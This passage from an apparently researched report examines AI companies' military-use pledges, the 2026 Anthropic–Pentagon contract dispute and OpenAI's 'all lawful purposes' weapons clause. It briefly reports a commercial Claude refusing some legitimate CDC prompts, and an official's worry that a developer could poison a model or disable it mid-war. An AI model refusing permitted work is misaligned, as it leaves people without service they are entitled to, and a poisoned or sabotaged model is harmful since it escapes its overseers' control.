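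OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, keep that ban and require the company's approval for any national security use. OpenAI can exempt chosen partners from some rules case by case. But every customer, including the military, must at least preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions such as the use of force.

OpenAI had explained what it means by this in its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships. It will not support systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" without appropriate human authorisation and limits that people have set. Under the principles, appropriate judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but not "a human decision on every discrete system action". A drone that a commander sends to hit any tank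 of a certain model in one valley during the next hour could pass this test, even though it is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

This is in some tension with what OpenAI wrote when it published the principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) described the company's Pentagon agreement as ruling out the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and called that restriction consistent with the principles. The two are consistent only in that a customer who obeys the agreement's stricter rule also obeys the principles' looser one. If the agreement ended, the principles alone would leave OpenAI free to support some autonomous weapons.

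The principles also allow offensive operations and, with closer review, other targeting work. OpenAI argues that the line between offence and defence is unhelpful because people can describe the same operation either way. This is reasonable, since people learned little about Maven from Google's promise of "non-offensive" uses. OpenAI is also more specific than the Pentagon's directive about how human review can fail. It warns that reviewers may defer to the software or lack time to assess its output, and it promises to consider whether they can exercise real judgment. The officer who accepted one Maven suggestion after another might not have met that standard.

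The pledge's meaning then depends on how OpenAI interprets "appropriate". OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which individual decisions build up into precedent. But courts normally publish their decisions, while OpenAI promises only to share its precedents "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow, so outsiders may never see how it has applied the word.

### Anthropic's policy and its exceptions

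Anthropic's published rules on weapons are stricter than OpenAI's, but they give less information about what the company allows the military to do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited customers from using Claude to produce, modify, design, market or distribute weapons. It also banned tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications".

Anthropic has since made the weapons section much longer. Its current *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, also bans developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and fitting weapons to drones or other uncrewed vehicles. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge, says the company had found several attempts to use Claude to develop software that guides or controls weapons. Anthropic's *2026 Usage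 Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's changes as clarifications of existing rules.

Both versions of the policy let Anthropic agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and its safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms. On its own, the policy's ban on operating targeting software would rule out much of what the US military has reportedly done with Claude. The exception was worded the same way in 2024 and in November 2026, after months of public argument about such exceptions.

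Anthropic does not list any use for which it will never make an exception. Neither version of its usage policy names fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, although Anthropic refused to give up its limits on both. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), an outside tracker's record of the dispute, attributes both limits to the usage policy, but the policy's bans are broader, and Anthropic could waive them for the Pentagon without changing the text. In this respect its published policy is weaker than OpenAI's, which sets a minimum standard for military customers, though a vague one.

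Anthropic described its exceptions in a June 2024 post, *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it, for example to fight human trafficking, uncover secret attempts at influence or sabotage, and give early warning of military activity. All other restrictions, including those on "the design or use of weapons", would remain. By 2026 Claude was reportedly helping US forces to identify targets in Iran. If those reports are right, then Anthropic had widened the exceptions, or it did not count helping to find a target as using a weapon, or the military broke the terms. Outsiders cannot tell from the published policy which of these happened.

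### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta also kept a public ban and made exceptions to it. The usage policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, prohibited military and warfare uses. In November 2024 Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama. Because customers can run the model on their own computers, Meta can do little to check how they use it.

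In 2018 Microsoft and Amazon took the opposite position from Google's. That October Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company would keep supplying the US military and would take part in the public debate about using AI responsibly. Staff who objected could ask to move to other work. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the same month that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Neither company had made a weapons ban like Google's, so neither could later be accused of abandoning one. Their position also affects other companies' promises. Suchman and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute both pointed out to The Intercept in 2024 that Microsoft, a major defence contractor, resold OpenAI's tools.

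The table applies the wording of the main pledges to three kinds of work.

| Pledge | Software that finds targets for people | Weapon that a person aims | Weapon that picks its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Google, since 2025 | Google weighs each case | Google weighs each case | Google weighs each case |
| Future of Life Institute, 2018 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it kills people |
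| Robot makers, 2022 | Allowed | Forbidden on their own robots | Forbidden on their own robots |
| OpenAI, before January 2024 | Forbidden, on the broad reading | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, since November 2026 | Needs approval | Needs an exception | Needs an exception and "appropriate" human judgment |
| Anthropic, since November 2026 | Forbidden without a government exception | Forbidden without a government exception | Forbidden without a government exception |

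### What a revocable pledge is worth

One could conclude from this record that such pledges are worthless. Google and OpenAI each dropped a ban when they wanted more national security work, without needing anyone's permission. Five months after Google's revision, both had Pentagon contracts. In response to the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the public should not have to rely on rules a company sets for itself and that lawmakers should turn the limits into law. OpenAI also supports legislation on autonomous weapons and has written that companies should not settle such questions alone.

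The other reading is that a public pledge makes a reversal more damaging to the company. Both companies behaved as if they expected some damage. OpenAI presented its change as an effort to make its policy more readable, and Google published a long post about its principles without mentioning what it had removed. Neither would have had much reason to play down the change if nobody had cared about the old promises. Google also kept its ban for more than six and a half years. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles.

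Google and OpenAI faced real consequences for changing their pledges, but these were too small to stop either company, and neither restored the wording it had deleted. Google's ban may have lasted as long as it did partly because the company had less to gain from military work in 2019 than in 2025. The pledges did make the reversals visible. Journalists could report each change within days because they had an exact phrase to look for, and OpenAI then had to explain its change.

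That advantage is weaker under the newer policies. A company that has promised "appropriate" human judgment can gradually accept less of it without changing the policy's wording. A company that makes exceptions in private contracts can keep a strict public ban while its largest customer works under other rules. Anthropic refused to give up two limits in February 2026 despite serious consequences, but its published policy would have let it give up both, so the refusal is poor evidence that published pledges bind companies.

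## Why Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms in 2026

The two limits that Anthropic refused to give up predated the 2026 dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

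These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in a lawsuit over the government's actions after the talks failed. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in a parallel case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Lin's account of the negotiations is more reliable than either side's public statements because it rests largely on facts that neither side disputed.

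The Pentagon accepted both limits at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company won its direct contract in July 2025. The limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

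In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon changed its position in September, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Officials told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

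On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand a general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. They had 180 days to do it, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, which would have given them until early July, more than four months after the deadline Hegseth later set for Anthropic. The order made a compromise harder, because Pentagon negotiators could no longer give Anthropic an exception without departing from it.

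The court record shows that the Pentagon made its lawful-use demand months before both this memo and Anthropic's questions about the Maduro operation that same month. Security Management, however, traces the dispute to the memo, and the Congressional Research Service describes the demand as a response to Anthropic's questions.

### What the emails show

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026 they exchanged emails and draft contract language, which became public in a court filing on 30 June.

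*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December helped set back the talks, and that Michael wrote on 14 January to restart them. The next day Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. On 15 February he was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, and told Michael in an email that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

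Besides dropping most of its restrictions, Anthropic proposed joint research to make AI more reliable in autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not take up the proposal. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. The Pentagon offered wider use of Claude, including on GenAI.mil, but only if the contract included the lawful-use clause. Michael discussed the two limits in substance and sent drafts of his own. Amodei and Michael both complained about press coverage during the talks. Michael later accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, although Hegseth was also talking to the press, saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

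### The missile question and the Maduro raid

Two episodes did particular damage. The first was a hypothetical question that Michael put to Amodei. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a scenario in which hypersonic missiles are heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help to stop them. A defence official gave a similar account in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said that the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

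The Post's source dated the exchange to January, but Albergotti dated it to early December. December seems more likely, because Michael later told the court about a 4 December meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in military operations, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restriction beyond the usage policy.

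Both accounts could be partly true. If a contract bans a use but allows exceptions on request, someone at the company has to grant them. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, while Michael took it to mean that officers with only minutes to act would have to call the company for permission. Agreeing on missile defence in advance settles that case, but not emergencies the contract doesn't anticipate.

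The second episode was the capture of Maduro, in which the military reportedly used Claude through Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior administration official's claim that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

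In a memo of 2 March, Michael cited an apparently identical incident as evidence that Anthropic was hostile, writing that its leaders had questioned a use that their existing terms "clearly permitted". The evidence for his claim is thin. The District Court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

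The quarrel shows how little each side trusted the other. Anthropic had almost no way to find out whether a customer was keeping to the contract except by asking. The Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might interfere during an operation.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them and who "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

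In his remark about other suppliers, Hegseth overstated how easily the Pentagon could do without Claude and how much Anthropic differed from its competitors. The official who spoke to Axios before the meeting had conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. On the morning of the deadline, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on CNBC that OpenAI and most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

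On 26 February, Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's public answer in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". That night Michael wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk.

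Negotiations continued on the morning of 4 March, when Michael thanked Amodei for a quick draft and sent back what seems to have been revised contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Later that day Anthropic received the formal designation, which Hegseth had signed on 3 March. On 5 March Michael announced on X that there was no active negotiation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei still believed that they had been very close to a deal.

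A leak may have helped end these last talks. On 4 March The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies" and called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Semafor reported that the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. But officials had made the designation on 3 March, and Lin found no sign that they knew of the memo then.

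The last exchange suggests that the two sides were closer on wording than they sounded in public. Michael may have written "very close" to hurry Anthropic into signing, but he would have had little reason to send a new draft if the Pentagon had been unwilling to accept any limit.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. In the statement of 26 February, Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He accepted that even fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", might prove critical to national defence.

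He then argued that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons. A model that misidentifies a target could kill civilians or American troops, with no human in the loop to catch the mistake. Such weapons also lack the judgment of trained soldiers, so they would need proper oversight and guardrails, which he said "don't exist today". Anthropic would therefore not knowingly supply Claude for such weapons, but it would work with the Pentagon to improve the technology.

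Amodei's argument differs from the moral objection many people have to autonomous weapons, that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Someone who holds that view would oppose even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, while Anthropic could support it once engineers had shown that it worked. His argument also differs from the position of the Google employees who protested against Maven, many of whom did not want their company in the business of war at all. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

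Anthropic had concerns besides reliability. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and discussed the need for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This concern is about who controls the weapons. More reliable weapons would increase the danger, because a government could trust them to do what soldiers might refuse. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A more reliable model would therefore have answered the argument that Amodei pressed on Michael, but perhaps not all of Anthropic's objections.

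Another objection is that testing weapons is the Pentagon's job. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before the military uses it. If Claude is too unreliable to control a weapon, it should fail those tests. Anthropic replied, in effect, that it knows its own models best, including the rare cases in which they go wrong. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to listen to the company, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision.

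A limit based on reliability also needs a way to end. Models improve quickly, and whoever decides when they are reliable enough also decides when the military can use them in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's offer of joint research would have helped produce evidence of reliability, but the two sides would still have had to agree on who judged it.

The second disputed use was mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic objected to what the law already allows, so a promise to stay within the law would not have met its concern. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could assemble such scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale lawmakers had not foreseen.

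### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's central claim was that Anthropic should not have authority over military decisions. In announcing the designation, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

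This argument is serious because voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary and cut the budget, but neither can do much about a chief executive who misjudges acceptable risk. If each supplier could attach its own rules to the use of force, the military would be fighting under many different private policies, and some suppliers might have far worse judgment than Anthropic.

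Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The two sides differed over whether refusing to supply a product for one purpose amounts to making such a decision. In an ordinary purchase it doesn't, because the customer can buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The Pentagon's position is stronger where it has come to depend on the product, because an officer who discovers a restriction during an operation can't find another supplier then. Michael acknowledged on a podcast that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department (Fortune, 2026).

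The second part of the Pentagon's case is that a supplier's restrictions are an operational risk. The senior official who spoke to Axios said there was a considerable grey area around both limits, and argued that the Pentagon could not negotiate with Anthropic over each use or have Claude unexpectedly block one. The grey area is real, because if Claude fired at incoming missiles while an operator watched, the two sides could have disagreed over whether the weapon was "fully" autonomous, although Anthropic says it had agreed to missile defence. Lawyers would have had to settle many such cases, and an officer might not have time to ask them.

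The concern about blocked requests also had some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, which has different safeguards. But a similar refusal could be dangerous in combat.

Michael went further and warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model", or train it to hallucinate or ignore instructions. In the memo of 2 March he wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. This was the weakest part of the case. Anthropic gave the District Court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are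 opaque. A company could still sabotage a model before delivering it, but that is true of every supplier, including those that accept a lawful-use clause.

Michael also wanted several suppliers on "the same exact terms", because the Pentagon needed redundancy. If one company withdrew or its model failed, the military could switch to another without checking whether the second company's contract allowed the same operations. An exception for Anthropic would have made switching harder and given its competitors a reason to ask for exceptions too.

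### Why the Pentagon would not write the limit down

On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a contract term forbidding both should have constrained it very little. According to Anthropic, Amodei told officials that he knew of no case where the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

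Parnell answered that the Pentagon would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" on which it makes operational decisions. On this view, who sets the rule matters even when both sides agree on its content. Officials can interpret their own policy and change it in an emergency, but a contract gives the supplier a say in what the rule means. The Pentagon would have to defend its reading of "autonomous" to a company that might disagree, and perhaps to a judge.

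Anthropic wanted the limit in the contract so that the Pentagon could not change it alone. No US law bans fully autonomous weapons, so a lawful-use clause would have left only the Pentagon's own policy as a limit, and that policy does not ban them either. Parnell's assurance of human involvement was also narrow. A commander who launches a weapon that then finds its own targets has been involved, so the Pentagon could keep Parnell's promise while using weapons that Anthropic would consider fully autonomous.

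Later events made Anthropic's caution look reasonable. Within four months of Parnell's February statement, Trump had ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, and in September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. Parnell may have been sincere, but these events suggest that a contractual ban might soon have constrained the Pentagon, and that a spokesman's account of what the Pentagon wanted was a poor substitute for such a ban.

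The Pentagon's explanation is a stronger objection to a contract that makes officers ask the supplier for exceptions than to a fixed ban with agreed definitions. Under a fixed ban, the supplier would have nothing to approve. The ban would still have bound the military in an emergency, and its definitions would have been hard to write, but governments regularly sign contracts with both problems. But Hegseth's January memo ruled out any restriction beyond the law, however clearly written.

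Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor quoted in Security Management, thought Congress could have prevented much of the dispute. He argued that if it had passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military. The phrase "all lawful uses" would then have included those limits, and elected officials would have set them.

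## What "all lawful purposes" permits

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three red lines. One of them was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic such a limit, and the contract clause OpenAI published is much narrower than the red line. It forbids directing autonomous weapons only where some other rule already requires human control, and few US rules do.

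### The weapons clause, phrase by phrase

The clause opens by permitting use of the system for all lawful purposes, provided the use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an analysis for the research lab Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) point out that "applicable law" only repeats "lawful", and that "operational requirements" are whatever the Pentagon's operations require. They think the protocols also add little, because none are yet established and the military could set its own.

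They slightly overstate their point about the protocols, since Directive 3000.09 has required testing and senior review for years. But the Pentagon writes its own rules and does not always follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

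The contract says the AI system will not be used to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Without that condition, the ban would come close to OpenAI's red line. As written, it applies only to weapons for which such a rule requires human control, and the Pentagon already has to obey those rules. The clause therefore adds no new limit. It does give OpenAI a remedy, because OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the rule, whereas outsiders normally have no way to enforce a Pentagon directive.

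No US law requires a person to control each attack, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that "judgment" is a looser standard than "control", so the directive never triggers the ban in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI could reply that both sides must have had some rule in mind, or they would have had no reason to include the ban.

Two other terms could narrow it. "Independently" may exclude a model that picks targets while an operator watches, or after a commander has approved the mission. "Autonomous weapons" has no definition in the published text, and CSIS notes that people still apply the term to the drone or missile, not to the software commanding it. Suppose a model on a server picks out a truck and sends a simple drone to its coordinates. Because the drone cannot choose anything, the Pentagon could argue that the model is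 directing an ordinary weapon. The same sentence also covers "other high-stakes decisions", but again only where existing rules require a human's approval.

The clause ends by citing Directive 3000.09, with its date of 25 January 2023, and stating that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of current policy that creates no obligation. That reading seems too strict, because the sentence uses "must" and courts generally prefer to give every part of a contract some effect. But a duty to test AI in autonomous weapons makes sense only if the Pentagon may use AI in them.

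Several people with relevant experience saw little in the clause that would restrict the Pentagon beyond existing law. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI said that the only real restriction beyond the law was Pentagon policy, and that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor, increasingly doubted that the terms restricted the Pentagon in substance. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, that the words after "all lawful use" were mostly "window dressing". Howard and Versweyveld selected these comments to support their case, and everyone was working from an excerpt, because OpenAI has not published the full contract.

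On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance to their agreement, prohibiting the deliberate tracking of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Amodei had complained that the government can lawfully buy such data, so the addition appears to forbid something the law allows, though the words "deliberate" and "consistent with applicable laws" weaken it. The Pentagon thus accepted something close to a use restriction on surveillance three days after breaking with Anthropic, but OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons.

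### Whether the contract fixed the rules at signing

In response to the worry that the Pentagon could rewrite its policy, OpenAI said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the government later changes them. When someone on X asked which words achieved this, Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, pointed to the clause and said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law "at the time the contract is signed".

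Howard and Versweyveld answer that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use. One of their main authorities is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley*, a 1911 Supreme Court case. In 1871 the railroad had given the Mottleys free lifetime passes to settle a claim for injuries. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honouring them, and the couple sued. They lost because nobody can enforce a contract once a later law has made it illegal to perform, even if the contract was valid when made. Otherwise people could use contracts to exempt themselves from future laws.

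By the same reasoning, if Congress banned a use of AI in weapons, the Pentagon could not rely on an older contract that had allowed it. But OpenAI was worried about the government loosening the rules, and *Mottley* is less help there. The railroad could not honour the passes without breaking the law, whereas the Pentagon could keep following a stricter old policy after adopting a looser one, because the new policy would allow more uses without requiring them. *Mottley* therefore does not prevent the two sides from agreeing to keep the 2023 standards, though they would still have had to put that agreement in writing.

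*United States v. Winstar*, from 1996, is closer. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, which left the merged banks insolvent. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", much like OpenAI's "applicable law". Howard and Versweyveld take the decision to mean that such wording also covers later laws. In their view, the government can still change the law whatever it has signed, and the only open question is whether it owes damages.

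The banks won in *Winstar* because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises. The case supports Howard and Versweyveld on the meaning of "applicable law", but it also shows that the government can make a binding promise about a particular rule if the contract is clear enough. The banks' remedy was money, and a similar award might compensate OpenAI but would not undo a strike that had already happened.

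The government also has a defence under the sovereign acts doctrine, which says that it is not liable as a contracting party for the effects of "public and general acts" it performs as a government. In 2008 a federal appeals court called the doctrine "inherent in every government contract". If Congress passed a law on all military AI, the doctrine might well defeat a claim by OpenAI. It is less clear that the doctrine would protect the Pentagon if officials loosened their own weapons policy and then cited the change to escape their promise.

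Parties to a contract can include a freezing clause, also called a stabilisation clause, under which only the law in force at signing applies. These clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, where a foreign company may fear that the host government will change the rules after it has invested. In OpenAI's contract, such a clause might define "Department policy" as Directive 3000.09 as issued on 25 January 2023, regardless of any later changes by the Pentagon.

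The published excerpt contains no such definition. Howard and Versweyveld argue that clauses freezing the law as it stood at signing would be unnecessary if ordinary references to the law already had that meaning. The experts they consulted had never seen such a clause in US government procurement, and they doubt that a court would enforce one against the government. That doubt is reasonable for a clause meant to block the effect of a later act of Congress, but less so for one in which the Pentagon promises to keep following its own policy.

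OpenAI's best textual evidence is the directive's date, which the contract had little need to include if later versions would also apply. But lawyers also use dates to identify documents, and this one appears only in the sentence on testing. The ban refers to "Department policy" without a date. The unpublished parts of the contract could contain a freezing clause, although it would be odd for OpenAI to publish the weaker language and withhold the stronger. Mulligan's account of OpenAI's intent could also matter if the Pentagon's negotiators knew of that intent and accepted it when they signed. There is no public evidence that they did, and Hegseth had ordered officials in January to put "any lawful use" into such contracts.

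Howard and Versweyveld's reading fits the published words better than OpenAI's. But even if OpenAI were right, it would gain little. The 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so a contract that permanently fixed that policy would still allow them.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Within months, the government was changing the policy that OpenAI said it had fixed in place. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. If "Department policy" in OpenAI's contract means the policy in force at the time, the ban could now change every year.

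Trump's instructions do not make clear whether the new directive should be looser or stricter. He told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. He also told them to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the new directive applies this requirement strictly, it might require operators to be able to step in. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so outsiders may not be able to tell everything the relevant rules require, even if they have the contract's wording.

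A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth that a 90-day deadline raised "serious questions" about whether anyone had properly analysed the risks (Gallego, 2026). Most of his argument was about American forces. If the Pentagon weakened its tests and reviews, an autonomous weapon might fire on US or allied troops, or on civilians in a country that hosts them, and that country might then restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

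Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of decision-support software. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its office for such weapons, had staff working on civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wanted answers by 26 June. He had not received any when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

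His argument against rushing is good, but nobody outside the Pentagon knew whether the update would weaken the directive. Horowitz, who had led the 2023 revision, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said that any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months. That is a good argument for annual reviews, and a reason for a supplier not to tie its own limit to the policy.

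By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive had appeared in public. The 2023 text appears to remain in force, and outsiders do not yet know what the revision will change. The Pentagon has kept organising for autonomous warfare. According to Vincent, an internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing the new Autonomous Warfare Command's first permanent commander. Officials also have until the end of December to confer with Congress about the command's powers. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate "available authorities as necessary".

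### One request under three sets of rules

Suppose a unit asks to use OpenAI's model to choose targets for an armed drone. An officer limits the attacks to mobile missile launchers in one valley during a one-hour period. The model then analyzes the drone's video, decides which objects to attack and directs the drone to them. Nobody approves the individual choices. OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment would prevent this use, but that is a technical obstacle, and this section is about what the contract allows.

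Under the 2023 directive this is an autonomous weapon that needs testing and senior approval. Those officials could decide that the officer exercises an appropriate level of human judgment by choosing the valley, hour and target type. No policy would then require a person to control each choice of target, so the ban in OpenAI's contract would not apply. OpenAI would have grounds for complaint only if the Pentagon broke its own rules, for example by skipping the tests.

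The Pentagon could issue a looser directive that shortens the tests and lets a field commander approve drones whose targets the model chooses, without senior review. If the contract follows current policy, as Howard and Versweyveld argue, a unit could then use the model sooner and with less scrutiny. If the contract freezes the 2023 standards, as OpenAI says, the Pentagon must still meet them before the model can choose targets. Both readings let the model choose targets eventually, so in this case the dispute affects only the procedure.

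Finally, if Congress passed a statute requiring a person to approve each target before an attack, the request would no longer be for a lawful purpose, and the ban would apply because the law now required human control. OpenAI's reading would not change this, because a contract cannot authorise what a statute forbids.

| Rules in force | If the contract follows current rules | If it fixed the rules at signing |
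|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Allowed after tests and senior approval | Allowed after tests and senior approval |
| Looser directive | Allowed on the looser terms | Allowed after the 2023 tests and approvals |
| Statute requiring approval of each target | Forbidden | Forbidden by the statute |

### A restriction that gives the same answer each time

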